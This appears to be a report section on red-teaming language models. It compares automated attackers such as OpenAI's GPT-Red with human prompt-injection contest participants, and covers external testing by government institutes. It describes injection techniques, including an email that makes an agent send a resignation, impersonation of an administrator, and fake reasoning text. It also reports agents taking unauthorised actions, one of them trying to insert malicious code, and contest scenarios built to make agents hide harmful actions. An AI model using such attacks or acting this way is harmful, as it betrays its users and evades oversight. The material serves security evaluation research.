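Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box methods, including reinforcement learning and attacks written by people, compete well with white-box ones against language models. They recommend using both because the two kinds of method find different failures. Much of their evidence for the power of gradients comes from image models, where an attacker can adjust each pixel slightly, but text doesn't allow such small changes.

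*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* is more favourable to queries. It treats black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit because querying gives concrete evidence about the system itself. The same test works on systems with very different designs, the results reflect how the system behaves in practice, and black-box access carries less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, since the minimum for a useful audit may still be too little for a thorough one.

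### What OpenAI's attackers could see

OpenAI's two best-documented attackers did not rely on its models' gradients, although OpenAI has full access to those models and could have built an attacker that did.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the earlier attacker, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to find prompt injections against the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacker could send a draft attack to a simulator, which ran the browser agent as if it had come across the draft on a page or in an email. The simulator returned the agent's complete reasoning and actions, and the attacker could revise and retest the draft several times before submitting a final version.

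One attack it found was an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to their chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. An attack like this depends on a long series of actions, so a trace is far more informative than a record of whether the attack succeeded.

OpenAI does not show these reasoning traces to customers and says they give its attacker an advantage over outsiders. It does not report how much they improved the results. It says that in the long term it wants to make full use of resources including white-box access to its models, which suggests it had not yet done so.

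GPT-Red worked under similar conditions. OpenAI changed the weights of both attacker and defenders during training, but the attacker itself could only submit drafts and study the feedback. Wallace and colleagues limited the number of queries. After each one, GPT-Red could receive the defender's actions, comments from the judges and often the token probabilities, though the feedback varied between environments. It could not alter protected files, such as the file containing a user's standing instructions for a coding agent.

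In scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection competition, an untrained GPT-5.5 attacked GPT-5.1 much more successfully when it could test its drafts through queries alone than when it had to write an attack without feedback. The researchers don't report separate results with and without token probabilities, so the value of having access to them is unclear.

These conditions are meant to represent a realistic attacker. The restrictions on what GPT-Red can change are realistic, but it sees token probabilities and a full record of what the defender did, which an outsider rarely would. Its success rates therefore come from an attacker that is better informed than most outsiders.

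In a test on a vending machine in OpenAI's office, GPT-Red's access was closer to an outsider's. Andon Labs had built an AI agent that ran the machine, talked to customers on Slack and set prices. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise on, but had incomplete information about the underlying model and the software around it. It achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. This is only one system, but it shows that a good simulation can sometimes replace access to the target.

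### Using another model as a stand-in

Outsiders without the target's weights can develop attacks on a model whose weights are public and then try them on the target. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from gradient searches on open models. Perez and colleagues expected this approach to work best when the public model makes predictions similar to the target's, the same reasoning that supports using a copy of the target to attack it.

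More recent evidence on transfer is less favourable. Wallace and colleagues describe attacks found by gradient search as difficult to transfer to new models and settings. Attacks that an early GPT-Red tailored to one defender did not always work on others. But attacks that imitated the target's reasoning worked on a wide range of models. Attacks seem to transfer when they exploit a weakness that many models share, such as difficulty telling their own reasoning from text that someone else wrote.

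A stand-in model is more useful for finding candidate attacks than for showing that the target is safe. An attack that works on both models reveals a real failure in the target, but if every attack fails on the target, the stand-in may just have different weaknesses.

Attacks that fail to transfer can still be useful. Perez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could train a new attacker on attacks on other models, which would take less effort than starting from scratch.

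### What outside testers receive

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do much of the outside testing. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what the company gave each of them.

AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. It received:

- helpful-only versions of the models
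- unreleased prototypes of the safeguards
- OpenAI's internal policy guidance on biological misuse
- the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for misuse
- test settings in which OpenAI had switched off some protections, including account bans

With some protections off, AISI could test parts of the system separately, which Casper and colleagues had said black-box auditors could not do. AISI did not need the weights for this. It submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI fixed problems and sent back new versions for testing.

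OpenAI reports that by the end, attacks that worked on many requests and got past the whole system required sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation alerts while they were being developed. An ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing. This supports the 2022 argument that limits on outsiders help the defender, although the limits here were monitoring and bans more than caps on the rate of queries.

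CAISI had less access. It got an early look at ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and later tested the released product. It found two security vulnerabilities and combined them with a hijacking attack on the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using in that session. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report.

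CAISI, an outside team, used ChatGPT Agent to help find these vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent itself. There is no mention of CAISI having access to its weights. But people did much of the work, and the vulnerabilities were partly in ordinary software.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that the deepest technical access any of OpenAI's outside testers had was to a helpful-only or base model through an API. They could therefore compare a model with and without its safeguards, but they could not fine-tune it or compute gradients. The longest continuous access before a release lasted between two and three weeks. AISI's work on safeguards lasted longer, but it took place in rounds as OpenAI made changes.

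Anthropic made similar arrangements. Ticong (2026) says in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that by September 2025 the company had given government researchers models at several stages of development, configurations unavailable to the public, early safeguards and data about its classifiers. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic credits the two institutes with materially improving the security of its systems.

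These arrangements are voluntary. Ticong, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic did not let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. Mythos 5.1 is available only to selected US organisations. The generally available Fable 5.1 runs on the same underlying model but blocks some sensitive work, so testing it can't fully replace testing Mythos. Neither side has said their cooperation is over. AISI can still find failures if it tests Mythos 5.1 later, but Anthropic can no longer fix them before launch.

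Deeper access also carries risks, so a tester who receives a less guarded model needs a secure place to run it. AISI had earlier tested models, including Mythos 5, on cyber tasks with internet access and with the developers' cyber safeguards off. It recorded 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of the actions involved Mythos 5. In one run, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, but a person rejected the code. Anthropic later paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring.

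Some outside reviewers work mainly with documents. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Casper and colleagues call this outside-the-box access. METR also tests models directly. According to its *Featured Research*, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens for its work, and it takes no payment for risk assessments.

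In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, and he presented this access as a first step. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine models' alignment during training, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes the access as permanent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

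The idea resembles a 2024 proposal by Casper and colleagues. To reduce the risk of leaks, they suggested that auditors could work with the full model in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Another option was an interface that would let auditors run tests on the weights but not copy them.

Employee-level access might not include the model's weights, since a company may restrict them even among its own staff. Evaluators who can follow training could still answer questions that querying the finished model could not, such as whether a version trained without automated attacks was less robust. OpenAI did not publish that comparison for GPT-5.6.

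## Whether self-found attacks match those of people and other models

Testing a model with attacks from a closely related model shows how well it resists that attacker, but the developer's customers also need it to resist people and unrelated models. The best evidence on how such attacks compare with people's comes from a 2025 contest in which people attacked AI agents, because OpenAI later ran GPT-Red on scenarios from the same contest.

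### The 2025 prompt injection contest

The AI security company Gray Swan ran the contest, and the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

In each of the 41 scenarios, the participant controlled one piece of text, such as an email, a product review or a comment in a code file. An agent would read this text while doing an ordinary task for its user. The participant could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which harmful action to make the agent take. In one scenario, the agent was checking for urgent emails, and the participant had to make it mark a message about a contract deadline as read so that the user would miss it.

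Most scenarios also required the agent to hide what it had done. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored its final reply from 0 to 10 on concealment and sometimes on other criteria, such as misleading the user. In 32 scenarios, an attack had to pass both checks.

The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Excluding four pilot scenarios, people successfully attacked Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini in all 37.

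Participants could try an attack, read the agent's response and revise the attack before asking for a formal verdict. They also knew more about the conversation than a real attacker usually would. But they didn't know which model they were attacking, because the website gave the models random names.

### GPT-Red against people

Wallace and colleagues rebuilt the contest's scenarios inside OpenAI, removed the human-written attacks and had GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red write new ones. The defender was GPT-5.1, which was added to the contest for the second of its two main waves. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals.

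According to OpenAI's announcement of the work by Wallace and colleagues, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without testing it, but much better when it could query the defender. So part of GPT-Red's lead over people comes from being able to search for an attack.

OpenAI doesn't explain how it calculated the 13%, and the contest data suggest that it isn't the share of scenarios in which anyone beat GPT-5.1. Dziemian and colleagues compiled a set of successful attacks, with at most nine for each combination of model and scenario. The set includes 109 attacks on GPT-5.1, so these must come from at least 13 scenarios, or 35% of the 37 in the two main waves.

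The 13% may be an average over individual human attacks, since the GPT-Red paper describes the result as an average success rate. OpenAI may also have used only some of the scenarios. If the figure is an average over individual attacks, it compares one human attack with the final result of GPT-Red's search, which would exaggerate GPT-Red's lead over a group of people who can all keep trying.

GPT-Red also had more exposure to the target model than the human participants did. It was trained against OpenAI's earlier models up to GPT-5.5, which probably included GPT-5.1 or similar models. The human participants varied widely in skill and effort, and the 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the activity. Comparing GPT-Red with the best participants would be a harder test.

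Wallace and colleagues caution that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, because people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses. The contest couldn't measure the ability to find these well, since the organisers had already chosen the task, the place for the attack and the harmful goal.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) describes GPT-Red as weak at attacks that unfold over several messages and limited at hiding instructions in images. OpenAI says human testers will continue to cover both. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the results promising but said human expertise remains critical.

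### Trials against working agents

GPT-Red's successful attack on the office vending machine used made-up metadata to make a message look like it came from a trusted administrator. OpenAI disclosed the vulnerabilities and says new safeguards are in testing.

No person or other model attempted the same goals, so the trial doesn't show whether people would have found this attack. They might well have, because impersonating someone in authority is an old trick. Contest participants used some version of it in more than 111,000 attempts.

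The ten data-theft scenarios described earlier compare GPT-Red only with GPT-5.5. Both models attacked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, running on GPT-5.4 mini, and GPT-Red got further with fewer tokens. Since GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5's weights, its advantage must come from its training as an attacker rather than from a closer relationship to the target.

### Attacks that work on one model but not another

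GPT-Red's attacks on one defender often failed on others, as described earlier. Dziemian and colleagues tested whether human attacks carry over between models. They took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against at least one model and reran them on all 13 models and two more. The table shows how often attacks that beat one model also worked on others.

| Model the attack first beat | Success rate on other models |
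|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44% to 81% on every other model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 1% to 5% on Opus 4.5, more than 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that beat a robust model usually work on weaker ones, but the reverse is rarely true. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that getting past strong safety training requires exploiting a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions. They also warn that participants could adapt an attack from one model to another, which may make attacks appear to transfer more easily than they do.

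Resisting attacks found against an older, weaker relative is therefore poor evidence that a new model is robust. Attacks found against the new model itself are more informative and may also be good tests for other companies' models.

### When the attacker is more capable than the target

An outsider may also have an attacker model that is more capable than the target. To measure how much this matters, Panfilov and colleagues removed the refusal behaviour from 22 models with public weights and used them to attack 29 targets. They tried four methods, including PAIR, with up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. For each attacker and target, the success rate is the share of requests for which at least one attempt worked, using the best of the four methods.

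They measured general ability by the share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. If the attacker's score is a and the target's is t, the capability gap is

δ = log(a / (1 − a)) − log(t / (1 − t))

The gap is zero when the scores are equal and positive when the attacker's is higher. For each target, the researchers then fitted the attack success rate s with a straight line:

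log(s / (1 − s)) = kδ + c

Across the targets, the median line has k = 1.73 and c = −0.79. For a target that scores 50%, it gives these predictions:

| Attacker's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 30% | 9% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 60% | 48% |

The middle row corresponds roughly to a model attacking a copy of itself with its refusals removed. A somewhat stronger outside attacker would succeed on about 50% more requests. The developer's results would also go out of date as more capable public models appeared, even if the target never changed.

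Four early Llama models were much more robust than their general ability scores predicted, and the median line excludes them. Panfilov and colleagues suspect this is because Llama 2 tends to over-refuse and Llama 3 was trained on attacks. Attackers' success was more closely related to their scores on social science questions than to those on science and engineering, possibly because jailbreaks rely on persuasion.

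In the prompt injection contest, a model's ability correlated only weakly with the success rate of attacks against it (r = −0.31), and the correlation was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

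The two results are compatible. The line describes how attackers of different ability perform against the same target, while the contest compared different companies' models against the same group of people. The contest also covered prompt injections, whereas Panfilov and colleagues studied jailbreaks.

Panfilov and colleagues' method is less suited to predicting what people or specially trained attackers can do. They forecast that people will become less effective as models grow more capable, but this treats a human tester as an attacker with a fixed score of 89.8%. People learn from each success and can apply what they learn to new goals. A trained attacker may also do far better than its general ability suggests, as the comparison of GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 shows. They acknowledge both limitations but add that attackers trained against one target often do poorly against newer ones.

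### Shared blind spots

Closely related models may have the same gaps. If OpenAI's models rarely produce a certain kind of attack, GPT-Red may not find it, and GPT-5.6, which trained on GPT-Red's attacks, may never learn to resist it.

One contest entry presented the agent's situation as a simulation with its own control panel. With small changes, the same template worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. One participant wrote all 63 of the successful attacks based on it. A test that did not include this idea would have missed a weakness common to many models.

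According to Panfilov and colleagues, people also discovered several tactics that automated methods don't find on their own, such as putting a request in the past tense or splitting it into harmless-looking parts. But people often miss the unnatural strings that gradient searches find, so testing with people leaves blind spots too.

But people and GPT-Red find some of the same techniques. An early GPT-Red learned to write text that imitates the target's reasoning, and Wallace and colleagues say it discovered this independently. Contest participants also used fake reasoning, in almost 14,000 attempts. Only 4.3% of these succeeded, but that was the highest success rate among the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified. The rate for all attempts was about 3.2%.

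Attacks of this type by the early version of GPT-Red succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. The two figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different tests and models, but they suggest that GPT-Red is strongest at refining an idea. SiliconANGLE quotes Dylan Hunn, one of its creators, describing it as "very, very good at finding exactly what will work".

An older OpenAI page, *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, reported that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that didn't work. GPT-Red clearly finds attacks that work, but its success rate doesn't show how many of the strategies known to people it can also find.

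A tester could estimate what is still missing by comparing two lists of attack types. If one attacker finds n₁ types, another finds n₂ and m types are on both lists, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Capture-recapture, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping, can also estimate how many types of attack remain unfound. Suppose a model finds 20 types, people find 15, and 10 are on both lists. The estimated total is 30 (20 × 15 ÷ 10). The model and people have found 25 between them, so about five are still missing.

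Now suppose the second list comes from a close relative of the first model and 14 of its 15 types are also on the first list. The estimated total is then only about 21, which is how many the two models have already found. The search looks complete only because both models try the same kinds of attack, which violates the formula's assumption that the two searches are independent.

### Judges that miss failures or invent them

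Comparisons between attackers also depend on the judge, especially when failures are rare. Suppose a tester makes 10,000 attempts and the target fails on 100 of them. The judge detects 90% of these failures but also wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies.

| | Number | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless replies | 9,900 | 198 |
| Total | 10,000 | 288 |

The measured failure rate is 2.9%, almost three times the true rate, and more than two thirds of the flagged replies are harmless. If retraining then halves the number of real failures, the judge flags 244 replies, and the measured rate falls by only about 15%.

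A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct the result:

true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

But when failures are rare, this correction is very sensitive to the judge's assumed error rate. If the tester assumes that the judge wrongly flags 2.5% of harmless replies instead of 2%, the estimate drops from 1% to about 0.4%. Having people read all 288 flagged replies would be more reliable, but it wouldn't find the ten failures the judge missed. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged replies would contain only about one of them.

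The definition of success can matter as much as the judge's accuracy. In the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, but only about 53% of those cases also passed the check on its reply, for an overall rate of 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, fewer than a quarter of such cases passed the check. A company that cares mainly about the damage would count more failures than the contest did, including cases where an agent deleted a file and then admitted it.

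An imperfect judge does less harm while the attacker is searching. Panfilov and colleagues found that changing the judge that gave feedback during PAIR attacks hardly affected the success rate when a separate judge graded all 25 attempts afterwards. The choice of feedback judge did matter when only the attempt it ranked highest counted. A tester can therefore use a cheap judge during the search and save the expensive one for the final grading.

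### Tests that the developer designs

All the GPT-5.6 results described so far come from OpenAI's tests. Five of its six benchmarks for direct prompt injections consist of attacks from its own automated attackers. The sixth, TensorTrust, uses attacks from players of an online game. High scores on the first five show that training against these attackers worked, but they are weak evidence that the model resists attackers who use other methods.

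None of the human-written contest attacks worked on GPT-5.6, and they are a better test of whether it resists outsiders. But people wrote them against older models, and only 44 of the 2,679 attacks in the contest organisers' set came from successes against Opus 4.5, the attacks most likely to transfer. Another 344 came from successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues gave each company the attacks on its own models and on models with public weights, so OpenAI may not have received those that beat Opus.

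Replaying an attack once is also an unreliable test. Many of the contest's successful attacks failed when the organisers reran them on the same model. An attack that only sometimes works against GPT-5.6 could easily fail in a single replay.

The larger problem is that the people who wrote these attacks never had a chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), attackers who adapted to each target broke most of the 12 defences they tried, including many that had looked nearly perfect on fixed tests.

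When OpenAI let GPT-Red adapt to GPT-5.6 in the contest scenarios, about 3.8% of its attempts succeeded, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so it was best prepared for this attacker.

A stronger test would give skilled people and an unrelated model the same number of queries to GPT-5.6, let both revise their attacks, and have someone outside OpenAI grade the results. Dziemian and colleagues hope to repeat their contest every quarter with new scenarios and current models, which could supply the human attacks for such a test. The contest would not be fully independent, because the companies whose models take part also sponsored the first one and helped design its scenarios.
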